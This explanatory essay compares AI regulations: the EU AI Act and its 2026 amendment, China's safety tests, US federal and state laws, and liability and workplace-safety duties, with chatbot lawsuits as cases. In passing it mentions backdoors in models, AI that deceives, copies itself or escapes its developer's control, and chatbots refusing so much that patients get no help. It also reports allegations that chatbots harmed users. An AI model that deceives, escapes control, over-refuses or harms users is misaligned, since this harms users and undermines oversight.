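The original Article 5 banned eight practices. For example, companies may not collect facial images from the internet indiscriminately to build recognition databases, and employers may not use AI to infer their workers' emotions except for medical or safety reasons. Some of the bans are narrow. Police may not use AI to predict that someone will commit a crime based only on their profile or personality, but they may use it to support a human judgement that is already based on facts about a crime.

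Annex III lists high-risk uses, which the Act allows under conditions. It covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. These areas contain 25 specific uses, such as screening job applicants or pricing life insurance, so a reader could count either 8 or 25 categories. Annex I lists EU safety laws for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. AI also usually counts as high-risk if it is a safety component in one of these products and the product needs an independent safety assessment.

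Much the same duties apply to every high-risk use. The provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must manage risks throughout the system's life, examine its training data for bias, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. The system must also be suitably accurate and secure.

Under Article 99, the fines depend on the kind of breach. A company that engages in a banned practice faces a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaching the high-risk duties, the maximum is 15 million euros or 3%. A company with a turnover of 10 billion euros could owe up to 700 million euros for a banned practice and 300 million for a high-risk breach.

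A system can fall within Annex III and still escape most of the duties. Article 6(3) exempts systems that don't pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and describes four situations in which the exemption can apply:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human review.
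- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

Software that removes duplicate job applications would probably qualify for the exemption, but software that ranks the applicants would not, because it never covers systems that profile people. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, records its reasons and registers the system in an EU database. How much an Annex III entry constrains companies therefore depends partly on how broadly they interpret the exemption and how often the authorities check these decisions.

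The European Commission can amend Annex III without new legislation. It can add uses within the eight areas if they are at least as risky as those already listed, and it can remove uses that no longer pose a significant risk. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block a change within three months. The Commission cannot add a ninth area or a new ban this way, so the count of areas will stay at eight even if the Commission adds many uses to them.

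### How many systems the list catches

The number of entries in Annex III of the EU AI Act doesn't show how many systems each entry covers. One entry covers recruitment software, which thousands of employers use, while another covers lie detectors for migration authorities, which have very few potential buyers.

Measuring what share of AI systems a list makes high-risk requires classifying actual systems. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, tried to classify 106 systems from company functions such as marketing and human resources. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as not high-risk, and could not determine the status of the other 40%. The high-risk share of the sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58% under the same list.

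appliedAI worked from a draft of the Act, before the legislature had agreed on the final wording of Article 6(3), and its sample was not random. The percentages may be quite different for all systems on the European market today. But the study is good evidence that even specialists may be unable to tell from a list how much it covers.

In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Martin Ebers (2024) objects that the Act decides which systems are high-risk by assigning them to fixed categories instead of assessing the risk of each one. This can lead to too much regulation or too little. For example, a tool that polishes the language of official documents may fall within Annex III because of the sector that uses it, and its provider then has to show that the exemption applies, while health software that doesn't legally qualify as a medical device may escape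 the high-risk duties even if it could harm patients.

Ebers also argues that the EU never properly explained how it chose the high-risk areas, and that they are largely the result of political compromise. If so, the length of the list partly reflects what negotiators could agree on. The industry association CCIA Europe supported the research, which is a reason to be careful with Ebers's claims of over-regulation. But readers can assess the examples without trusting the association, and in some of them Ebers thinks the Act does too little.

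The main argument for fixed categories is legal certainty. A company that plans to develop recruitment software can check Annex III before it starts to see whether the high-risk requirements apply. If regulators assessed every system individually, the company might find this out only after years of work, and regulators in two countries might disagree about the same system. Fixed categories also mean that regulators don't have to prove that each system is dangerous.

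appliedAI's results weaken this argument, since a list that leaves 40% of cases unclear provides only limited certainty. Ebers doesn't propose to scrap the Act, however. The Commission could use its existing powers to base the categories on better evidence and to weigh the benefits of AI against its risks. Companies would keep a list they can consult in advance, and the list might match the actual risks more closely.

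### What the 2026 amendment changed

The European Union's July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is a useful test of whether strictness can change while a list stays the same. It added two bans to Article 5 but did not change Annex III. It also altered Annex I and created Annex XIV.

| List | Entries before | Entries after | Effect of an entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices (Article 5) | 8 | 10 | Bans the practice |
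| High-risk areas (Annex III) | 8 | 8 | Brings the high-risk duties, unless an exemption applies |
| Product laws (Annex I, Section A) | 12 | 11 | Can bring the high-risk duties for AI in these products |
| Product laws (Annex I, Section B) | 8 | 9 | Leaves most of the duties to the product law itself |
| Codes for AI systems (Annex XIV) | 0 | 22 | Describes what certification bodies may assess |

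The total number of these entries rises by 67%, from 36 to 60. Almost all of the increase comes from the codes in Annex XIV, such as "AI systems that process text data". These codes help authorities record which kinds of system a certification body is competent to assess, and they give developers no new duties.

Counting the laws listed in Annex I is just as misleading. The EU moved its machinery law from Section A to Section B, which left the total at 20, but most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to AI in machinery. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the machinery law, and these must apply by August 2, 2028. If it does this well, machinery makers will eventually face similar duties under a different law.

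The two new bans, on AI that produces non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, are a real addition. A company may not sell a system for these purposes. It also breaks the law if its system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and people can foreseeably and repeatedly get the system to produce such material without major technical changes. The bans therefore include a standard, because the developer of an ordinary image generator has to work out which safeguards are reasonable. According to the recitals, other laws, including criminal law, may already forbid some of the same conduct. The new bans probably matter most for the companies that supply the systems.

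The amendment temporarily made the Act less strict for high-risk systems. The duties for the uses in Annex III now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in products start in August 2028 instead of August 2027. The EU says it delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A company that sells recruitment software in December 2026 therefore has none of the high-risk duties it would have had without the amendment, even though the list that covers its software is unchanged.

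The delay will also have effects after 2027. If a company lawfully sells a high-risk system before the duties begin, it can keep selling the same design without meeting them. It loses this exemption if it significantly changes the design, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the postponement gives companies another 16 months to start selling Annex III systems under it. Developers update software often, so the exemption may not last long for many products.

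Other changes reduce the demands on companies directly. The original Act required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it sufficiently. Companies must now take measures to support this understanding but don't have to guarantee any particular level. The EU also reduced the maximum fines for companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized. For many breaches, the limit is now the lower of a fixed amount and a percentage of turnover, instead of the higher. For such a company with a turnover of 100 million euros, the maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties falls from 15 million euros to 3 million.

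Enforcement became stronger for some of the largest companies. The Commission's AI Office now supervises most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI within very large online platforms. It can inspect a company's premises, order the company to explain its systems, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until the company complies. These powers could make the Act considerably stricter for a company such as Google, if the AI Office has enough staff to use them.

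### China's 31 risks and their tests

TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) set minimum numbers of content-filtering keywords and model-testing questions for the risks on China's list of 31. These minimums varied between the list's five groups of risks.

| Group | Risks | Keywords per risk | Test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 200 | 50 |
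| Discrimination | 9 | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | No minimum | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | No minimum | 20 |
| Inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services | 2 | No minimum | 20 |

The document used "should" for the minimum size of the full collection, 10,000 keywords and 2,000 questions, so these minimums were only recommendations. It used "shall" for the pass thresholds, so they counted towards the overall result. A company had to put at least 1,000 questions to its model, and at least 90% of the answers had to be free of all 31 risks. The model had to reach 90% in each of three separate checks, done by human reviewers, by keywords and by a program that classifies content.

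A further test required the model to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, covering the 17 risks in the first two groups, and no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer. The second threshold prevents a company from passing by making its model refuse everything, a tactic that would work on AIR-Bench.

Companies also could not use a source of training data if more than 5% of its content was "illegal and unhealthy information", a term that covers 29 of the 31 risks. In a random sample of at least 4,000 items from the whole training set, at least 96% had to be acceptable.

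This is the strongest case so far for counting categories, because each extra risk adds a fairly definite amount of work. If TC260 had added a tenth kind of discrimination, companies following its recommendations would have needed at least 100 keywords and 50 test questions for it, as well as rules to help training-data labellers recognise it.

Even so, the 90% threshold applies to all the risks together. Suppose a company tests its model on 2,000 questions, of which 20 concern privacy. A model that fails all 20 and passes the rest scores 99%. A model could fail every question on nine risks with 20 questions each and still score 91%. Requiring 90% on each risk separately would make the threshold much stricter without changing the number of risks.

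Four of the 31 entries are catch-all clauses, such as "other types of discriminatory content". Some of the other 27 combine several harms, such as the promotion of violence, obscenity or pornography.

### The technical standard that replaced the 2024 requirements

A national technical standard from the Standardization Administration of China replaced these requirements on November 1, 2025. It lists the same 31 risks in the same five groups and still requires 90% of a model's output to be free of them. The list was formally binding within the 2024 document, but the list and the detailed test methods are now only for reference.

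Several duties changed while the count stayed at 31. The 2024 document required companies that built a service on someone else's model to use one on file with the authorities, and to assess the security of their supply of chips and software. Neither requirement appears in the main text of the new technical standard. But it requires companies to check their models regularly for backdoors, which are hidden ways of making a model misbehave, and it has a new section on models that run on users' own devices.

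The introduction to *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025) says that the technical standard supports filing and registration, through which the government controls access to the public market. A sales catalogue nevertheless lists it as a "recommended" national standard, which suggests that it is voluntary. China's interim measures on generative AI require a service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. The 2024 document told companies to submit their test results at this stage, in a report signed by the company's legal representative and the people responsible for safety and legal compliance.

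*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* calls this a licensing requirement, although the formal term is filing. The difference matters less if a company can't launch its service until the authorities accept the filing, because a recommended test can then be very hard to avoid. However, CSET, which translated the Standardization Administration of China's text, says it is unclear how enforceable the more demanding measures are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

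### Safety and censorship in one list

The first group in the Chinese list combines political censorship with safety measures that many other countries would recognise. It includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the image of the state and undermining national unity, as well as promoting terrorism and ethnic hatred. A model could fail on risks from this group either by helping a user criticise the government or by helping a terrorist recruit followers.

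Removing the three most clearly political entries would reduce the list from 31 to 28, so a count makes censorship look like a small part of the regime. The tests give a different impression, because they recommend at least 200 keywords for each risk in the first group but no minimum for privacy or for endangering someone's health. The refusal tests also leave out those two risks but cover the first group. A company could reasonably conclude that the authorities care more about political content than about whether a chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice.

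The political tests also include questions that a model ought to answer, including some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". A model that refused every question about politics could therefore fail. A model has to discuss these subjects while avoiding the content that the government forbids, which is probably harder than refusing.

The 2024 document told companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself, write malicious software or help create biological weapons, but it did not include these dangers among the 31 risks or set pass thresholds for them. The main text of the 2025 technical standard doesn't mention AI that copies itself or helps create biological weapons. China's regime may well be stricter than the EU's about what a chatbot says, but that doesn't make it stricter about the dangers that worry many AI safety researchers most.

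### The American order that mostly instructed agencies

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, matched 20 categories in the AIR taxonomy, only three fewer than the EU or China. It matched so many because it discussed many problems. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* notes that the order directed federal agencies to take 150 separate actions. Ebers's examples include evaluating the risks of AI in critical infrastructure, publishing reports on cybersecurity, and studying whether AI could help people develop biological or chemical weapons. Each of these tasks names a risk that can be counted, but an agency's report doesn't require companies to do anything.

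Four of the taxonomy's narrowest categories come from the order's passage on workers. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded* describes the disempowerment of workers as "prohibited" by the order, but the passage comes from a statement of policy about how people should use AI. The corresponding instruction was for the Department of Labor to publish principles and best practices for employers, who could have ignored them without breaking the order.

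The order did place one important duty on companies by requiring developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government. This duty probably constrained the largest developers more than all the passages about workers did, though it covered only a small part of what the order discussed. Some of the agencies' work could also have led to binding rules later.

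President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. A count of American risk categories based only on this order would have fallen from 20 to zero that day. The revocation ended the reporting duty and the agencies' instructions to prepare further measures, but general laws such as the Civil Rights Act continued to apply to AI. The drop in the count exaggerated the change in the law because the order had demanded less of companies than its 20 categories suggested.

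### Federal and state lists since the revocation

The United States had no comprehensive federal AI statute as of August 2026, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). An executive order directed officials to plan for American leadership in AI and remove barriers to its development. The resulting AI Action Plan of July 2025 contains more than 90 actions on subjects such as innovation, infrastructure and the government's own use of AI. Federal agencies still apply older laws to AI, and states supply many of the binding rules for particular uses.

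Congress has passed narrower laws. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Online platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law covers one kind of harm, but violators can go to prison. The same category can mean different things in two places. The American law targets the people who publish the images and the platforms that host them, while the EU's new ban also applies to companies that sell the AI systems.

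Texas passed a law with a broader list in 2025. It forbids people to develop or deploy AI with the intent to encourage suicide or crime, to discriminate unlawfully, or to produce child sexual abuse material, among other things. The intent requirement makes the law much less demanding than its list suggests. If recruitment software rejects far more women than men, that alone doesn't prove that its developer intended to discriminate. The AI Act's high-risk duties, once they apply, will require the developer to look for such bias regardless of intent, but a count of risk categories would give both laws the same point for discrimination.

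California's 2025 law on frontier AI concentrates on catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. The largest developers have to publish a plan for managing these risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents. Texas's law names more kinds of everyday harm, but a frontier developer that doesn't intend to harm anyone probably has more to do under California's.

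However, California's penalties are modest for companies of this size, at no more than 1 million dollars per violation. Under the AI Act, a developer of general-purpose models with a turnover of 10 billion euros could face a fine of up to 300 million euros.

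## General duties and liability: obligations without a list

The penalties in California's frontier AI law are modest, but a developer there could owe far more under the state's *negligence* law, which doesn't mention AI. Since 1872, the state's civil code has made people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill". Someone injured by a chatbot can win damages if the company owed them a duty to take reasonable care and caused the injury by failing to take it. AGORA leaves out general laws like this one, and a researcher who included them would find hardly any risk categories to count.

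### How much care is reasonable

The best-known formula for reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore, where he had been for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. He compared the burden of a precaution (*B*) with the probability of an accident (*P*) multiplied by the loss it would cause (*L*). An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if:

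*B < P × L*

Suppose a company offers a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. Without safeguards, there is a 2% chance each year that a wrong answer will cause an accident costing 10 million euros, an expected loss of 200,000 euros a year. The company can add three safeguards, one after another.

| Safeguard | Extra cost per year | Chance of an accident afterwards | Reduction in expected loss | Required? |
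|---|---|---|---|---|
| A filter blocks the riskiest answers | €20,000 | 1.2% | €80,000 | Yes |
| A pharmacist checks answers that the filter finds doubtful | €50,000 | 0.6% | €60,000 | Yes |
| The pharmacist also checks a sample of other answers | €25,000 | 0.4% | €20,000 | No |

A court has to compare the cost of each safeguard with the loss it would prevent, not with the whole remaining loss. Otherwise the third safeguard would seem required, because it costs 25,000 euros, which is less than the 60,000 euros of expected loss that remain after the second.

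Juries rarely do this arithmetic. They usually decide what a reasonable person would have done, and nobody knows the probabilities as precisely as they appear in the table. But the formula shows why negligence law doesn't need a list. *P* and *L* can describe any kind of accident, so a company can be liable for a harm the legislature never thought of, but only if the company could have foreseen it.

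Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a recent lawsuit by the parents of a woman with epilepsy. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping their daughter alive. An AI law that listed only fraud, discrimination and breaches of privacy would not apply to her death, but negligence law could if her parents prove their allegations.

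### Liability without fault

Under *strict liability*, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Many countries apply a version of this to defective products. The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm.

In the simplest economic model, the chatbot company takes the same precautions under both kinds of liability. Under strict liability, where it pays for every accident, its total yearly cost is 200,000 euros with no safeguards, 140,000 with the first, 130,000 with the first two and 135,000 with all three. It therefore chooses the first two, just as it would under negligence law. It spends 70,000 euros on safeguards in both cases, but only under strict liability does it also pay for the accidents that still happen, an expected loss of 60,000 euros a year.

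If the chatbot earns 100,000 euros a year before these costs, it makes a profit of 30,000 euros under negligence law and a loss of 30,000 euros under strict liability. Strict liability can therefore drive a product off the market without requiring any extra safeguards.

A legislature could adopt either kind of liability in one sentence. A count of categories would score both laws near zero and would not show how they differ.

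### Duties to keep workplaces safe

The UK's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to ensure the health, safety and welfare of their employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". They have a similar duty to protect other people their business may put at risk. Employers who breach these duties commit a crime. Courts can impose unlimited fines and imprison convicted individuals for up to two years.

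"Reasonably practicable" is a more demanding standard than the Hand formula. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal explained that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The third safeguard for the medical chatbot costs 25,000 euros and prevents an expected loss of 20,000. The Hand formula doesn't require it, but a British court applying the workplace test might, because the cost only slightly exceeds the benefit. The employer also has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more, whereas in a negligence case the injured person usually has to prove carelessness. Both differences make the workplace duty significantly stricter without adding a category of risk.

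British prosecutors have applied the Act to very different events. In 2005, a court fined the gas company Transco 15 million pounds over an explosion that killed a family of four. Two years later, a jury convicted the Metropolitan Police after officers shot Jean Charles de Menezes, an innocent man they mistook for a suicide bomber, and the court fined the force 175,000 pounds. A list of workplace hazards drafted in 1974 would probably not have included a mistaken police shooting.

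Enforcement varies from year to year. The Health and Safety Executive, the main regulator, recorded 493 cases that ended in conviction and 72.6 million pounds in fines in the year to March 2018. In the year to March 2021, it recorded 185 such cases and 26.9 million pounds in fines. The pandemic probably explains much of the fall, and both totals include breaches of more detailed regulations, but the general duty had the same wording in both years.

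The *general duty clause* of the US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 imposes a similar duty. It requires employers to keep workplaces free from "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. From January 2025, the maximum penalty was $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one. These amounts are small for a large company, but the regulator, OSHA, can also order employers to remove the hazard.

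OSHA used the clause against SeaWorld, a chain of marine parks, after a killer whale drowned a trainer during a show in 2010. OSHA had no rule about killer whales. The fine for breaching the general duty was eventually only 7,000 dollars, but SeaWorld also had to keep trainers away from the whales during performances, using barriers or a minimum distance. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2014. Separating trainers from whales changed a central part of SeaWorld's business, so the clause constrained the company more than the size of the fine suggests.

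Adding a specific rule can weaken the American general duty. If OSHA adopts a rule for a hazard, an employer who follows it generally satisfies the general duty for that hazard too. A new rule with modest requirements could therefore lengthen the list of regulated hazards while letting employers do less about the hazard it covers.

### The EU's liability directives

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, extends strict liability to software, including AI systems. Member states must apply it to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, while older products remain under the 1985 directive. The new directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

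A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive also helps injured people who may not know how an AI system works. If their claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows that the defect or link is likely.

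The directive is narrower than a general duty of care, however. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. Discrimination or a breach of privacy is not enough by itself to support a claim. A woman unfairly rejected by hiring software would need to rely on other laws, but a patient injured by the same company's medical software could use the directive.

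Lists and liability can also reinforce each other. A court presumes that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm that occurred. A company that ignores such a requirement in the AI Act may therefore be fined and also be easier to sue.

The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, could have presumed that a company's fault had caused what the system did. This could have helped people whose losses the product directive doesn't cover. But the Commission announced in February 2025 that it expected no agreement on the proposal, and the EU withdrew it that year. The withdrawal left injured people with less help than the Commission had planned, but it didn't change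 the number of risks listed in EU law, because the proposal had no list of risks.

### Colorado's duty of care

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), the state's original AI Act, imposed a duty of reasonable care that was narrower than ordinary negligence law because it covered only one kind of harm, algorithmic discrimination. The Act named 12 protected characteristics, such as age, race and limited proficiency in English, and included any others that state or federal law protected.

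The Act also contained detailed requirements. For example, a deployer had to assess the impact of its system every year. A company that met all the requirements was presumed to have taken reasonable care, although the attorney general could try to prove otherwise. This gave companies some of the certainty of a rule, while the general duty still covered cases the requirements didn't anticipate.

The Colorado General Assembly delayed the Act from February to June 2026, then replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which focuses on telling people about automated decisions.

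| | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Areas of decision-making | 8 | 7 (legal services dropped) |
| Duty of reasonable care against discrimination | Yes | No |
| Annual impact assessment | Yes | No |
| Notice to people affected | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation of an unfavourable decision | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Human review | Through a right to appeal, if feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |

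A count of areas falls by only one, or 12.5%, although the legislature removed the Act's central obligation. However, the new Act leaves existing remedies in place, including those under anti-discrimination and product liability law, and complying with it is no defence to other claims. It also voids contracts that make a developer pay for a deployer's unlawful discrimination, or a deployer pay for a developer's. For a developer that used to shift this liability to its customers, that provision could matter more than the removal of the duty of care.

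Only the attorney general can enforce the 2026 Act. The maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's summary, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Penalties can add up quickly if each person who got no notice counts as a separate violation. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually first give companies 60 days to correct a violation, where correction is possible. The legislature set aside just $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post.

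The Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, but enforcement may start later. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has challenged Colorado's law in court and will request a preliminary injunction within 28 days after the state finishes its rules. LawFuel, a legal news site, reports that enforcement of both Acts is stayed until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

The rules were still a draft in late October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, quotes the state as planning to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The Chamber objects that this promise doesn't bind the attorney general. For someone harmed by a careless company, the promise is a reason to expect little enforcement at first.

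### Lawsuits over chatbots

In October 2024, a mother sued Character.AI in Florida after her 14-year-old son, who had talked with the company's chatbot for months, killed himself. Her claims included negligence and strict liability for a defective product. In May 2025, the judge allowed most of the case to proceed, including claims about the app's design. Character.AI and Google, which had close ties to the company, agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others, so the Florida court never decided whether they were liable.

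Character.AI stopped letting minors hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, a drastic change for a service popular with teenagers. Lawsuits against the company were probably one reason, although regulators and journalists had also criticised it.

OpenAI now faces many more claims. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight suits by state attorneys general, all announced on October 14, and five by private plaintiffs. The states coordinated their work but filed separately, and their complaints share long passages. Later that week, Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three negligence suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old. *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (CBS News) reports another case, brought by a mother who blames the chatbot's design for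 her daughter's death.

It isn't clear how many of these allegations the plaintiffs can prove. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reports on families in San Francisco who are still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible. But OpenAI has to defend itself whether or not an AI law names the risk of suicide. If the plaintiffs succeed, judges and juries will have imposed obligations on chatbot makers that a count of AI statutes could not have shown in advance.

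### When a general duty is lax

The Harvard Medical Practice Study examined 1984 hospital records from New York and found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence filed a malpractice claim. People harmed by AI may be even less likely to sue if they don't know that a company used it. A job applicant who never hears back, for example, may never learn that software rejected the application.

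Suppose only one in ten accidents with the medical chatbot leads to a successful claim. Doing nothing then costs the company 20,000 euros a year in expected damages. The filter would cost 20,000 euros, and the company would still expect to pay 12,000 in damages. A company that cares only about money will do nothing under either negligence or strict liability, even though the written law is as demanding as before.

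A company with few assets has much the same incentive. If the chatbot's maker owns only 1 million euros, it can't lose more than that in a 10-million-euro accident, so its own expected loss is again 20,000 euros. Character.AI went bankrupt after serious revenue problems and lawsuits over the deaths of minors, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). People with unpaid claims against a bankrupt company may recover only part of what it owes them, unless an insurer or a richer defendant pays.

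Causation can be another obstacle, because families have to show that the company's failure contributed to the death, and people who confide in a chatbot about suicide may already be very ill. In a case over the death of a 16-year-old, OpenAI argued in November 2025 that he had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms. A company's list of forbidden uses can therefore help it resist a claim under a general duty by supporting the argument that the user was at fault.

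Colorado's 2026 Act gives companies another reason to add a prohibition to their policies. A general chatbot is exempt if nobody markets or intends it for important decisions about people and its acceptable use policy forbids such uses. Adding this prohibition lengthens the policy's list of banned uses, but it may also free the developer from duties under the Act.

General duties that regulators enforce can be weakened by a shortage of inspectors. OSHA has reported about 1,850 federal and state workplace inspectors, or one for every 70,000 workers. Even after an inspection, a broad duty can be hard to apply. In 2019, the commission that hears appeals against OSHA's decisions threw out a citation against a roofing company whose worker had died after collapsing in the heat. It found that OSHA had not proved that the conditions were hazardous enough or that the company had a feasible way to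 reduce the danger. A rule that required shade and rest above a certain temperature would have made the case easier for OSHA to prove.

Sometimes another statute blocks claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter burst during heart surgery, but the US Supreme Court held that federal law barred the patient's claims because regulators had approved the device before it was sold. Another federal law, Section 230, protects online platforms from many claims over what their users post. Courts have not settled how far it protects a company whose chatbot writes the harmful text.

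### Too much care or too little

Vague duties can make companies too careful as well as too careless. John Calfee and Richard Craswell analysed both effects in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984). Lawyers had long recognised that vague tests could deter too much, and Johnston (1991), in *Uncertainty, Chaos, and the Torts Process*, cites the paper among the economic work that showed they could also deter too little.

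Uncertainty has two opposing effects. It gives companies less reason to be careful, because a careless company may escape liability. It also gives them a reason to take more care than the law requires, because this reduces the risk of being wrongly held liable. In Calfee and Craswell's analysis, companies tend to take more care than the law requires when the uncertainty is modest, and less when it is great.

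The medical chatbot example shows both results. The table gives the company's total yearly cost, which is what it spends on safeguards plus the damages it expects to pay. The percentages are the chance that a court would hold the company liable after an accident.

| Safeguards | Clear test | Somewhat vague test | Very vague test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €200,000 (100%) | €200,000 (100%) | €120,000 (60%) |
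| Filter | €140,000 (100%) | €128,000 (90%) | **€80,000** (50%) |
| Filter and pharmacist | **€70,000** (0%) | €100,000 (50%) | €94,000 (40%) |
| Filter, pharmacist and extra sample | €95,000 (0%) | **€97,000** (5%) | €107,000 (30%) |

The cheapest option in each column is in bold. Under the clear test, the company takes the two safeguards that the Hand formula requires. Under the somewhat vague test, it also takes the third, which costs more than it saves but almost eliminates the risk of losing in court. Under the very vague test, it takes only the first, because extra care makes little difference to the verdict. The law could use the words "reasonable care" in all three cases.

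Diver mentioned regulators who believe that imprecise rules deter better. They could be right in the middle column's scenario but would be wrong in the last column's. Which column best describes AI will depend on how consistently courts decide cases like those against OpenAI. Early verdicts may reduce the uncertainty, but companies are choosing their safeguards now.

A law that is strict in this sense isn't necessarily a good one, because too much caution can also harm people. A company that fears an unpredictable court may withdraw a useful medical chatbot, or make it refuse so many questions that patients get no help.

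### Principles without sanctions

A law or policy can also have a short list and make few demands. The UK's 2023 framework for AI has five principles, which cover safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest decisions. The government asked existing regulators to apply these principles in their own fields, but gave the regulators no new powers to punish companies that breach them.

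Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is a statute, but it contains no penalties for private companies. Prabhakar and colleagues describe the Act as relying on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure. The government can therefore expose a company that behaves badly, which may matter to companies that care about their reputation but gives others less reason to change.

Both documents would score low in a count of risk categories, and so would the UK's 1974 workplace safety Act. Their low scores happen to match their mild demands, but the Act's score would badly understate how strict it is. If an AI-controlled robot crushes a worker in a British warehouse, the employer faces no penalty for ignoring the five AI principles, but it may face an unlimited fine for breaching its general duty under the Act.

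## Comparisons that come closer to measuring strictness

Some other methods of comparison do take account of the penalties and enforcement that a count of risk categories leaves out.

### Profiles instead of totals

*Comparing Apples to Oranges* profiles five AI regimes, two of them bills that had not passed. Its researchers read each text, interviewed regulators and independent experts, and filled in eleven metrics: adoption status, novelty, the maturity of the country's other digital laws, reach, enforcement, sanctions, practical machinery such as audits and technical standards, international cooperation, consultation, whether the law acts before or after harm occurs, and whether it targets technologies or uses. Some of their entries are:

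| | EU AI Act | China's interim measures | US executive order of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements before release | High | High, including registration | Mainly for the most powerful models |
| Requirements or remedies afterwards | Medium | High | Indirect liability only |
| Fines | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover | Set by other laws, such as the one on data protection | None of its own |
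| Orders to stop a service | Yes | Yes, in serious cases | None of its own |

China's measures and the American order each match 20 categories in the AIR taxonomy, but their enforcement provisions are very different. China's measures let officials suspend a service, while the order left sanctions to agencies' existing powers. Canada's bill would have created three new crimes, but it stalled.

The profiles don't include the size of a typical fine or how often anyone pays one. The researchers wanted to use only metrics they could assess without much discretion, but they don't define "high" or "medium". China's "high" refers to companies' duty to watch for misuse, while the EU's "medium" refers to remedies, so the grades describe different things. Some entries are also wrong or inconsistent. The EU profile lists terrorism and human trafficking under criminal charges, although these crimes appear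 in the AI Act to define when police may use live facial recognition. According to the same profile, the Act doesn't explicitly mention third-party audits, but the profile then quotes a passage that requires independent certification bodies to carry them out.

Prabhakar and colleagues propose a way to turn such profiles into scores. An evaluator first fixes a cutoff date and lists every official instrument in a country's portfolio. The evaluator then scores the portfolio on 25 criteria, each with several sub-criteria. Each score has a written description, from 1 (no relevant provision) to 5 (a detailed provision with a responsible actor and a procedure). If the evaluator can't tell from the search whether a provision exists, they mark the item "not scorable" instead of giving it a 1. A country can get credit for governing AI agents through general duties, even if its laws never use the word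 "agent".

One sub-criterion is legal force. Based only on each jurisdiction's main AI-specific documents, the researchers give the EU and South Korea a 5 because both have binding statutes, and Singapore a 2 because its framework is voluntary. Singapore could still score well on the detail of its guidance, which a category count does not separate from legal force.

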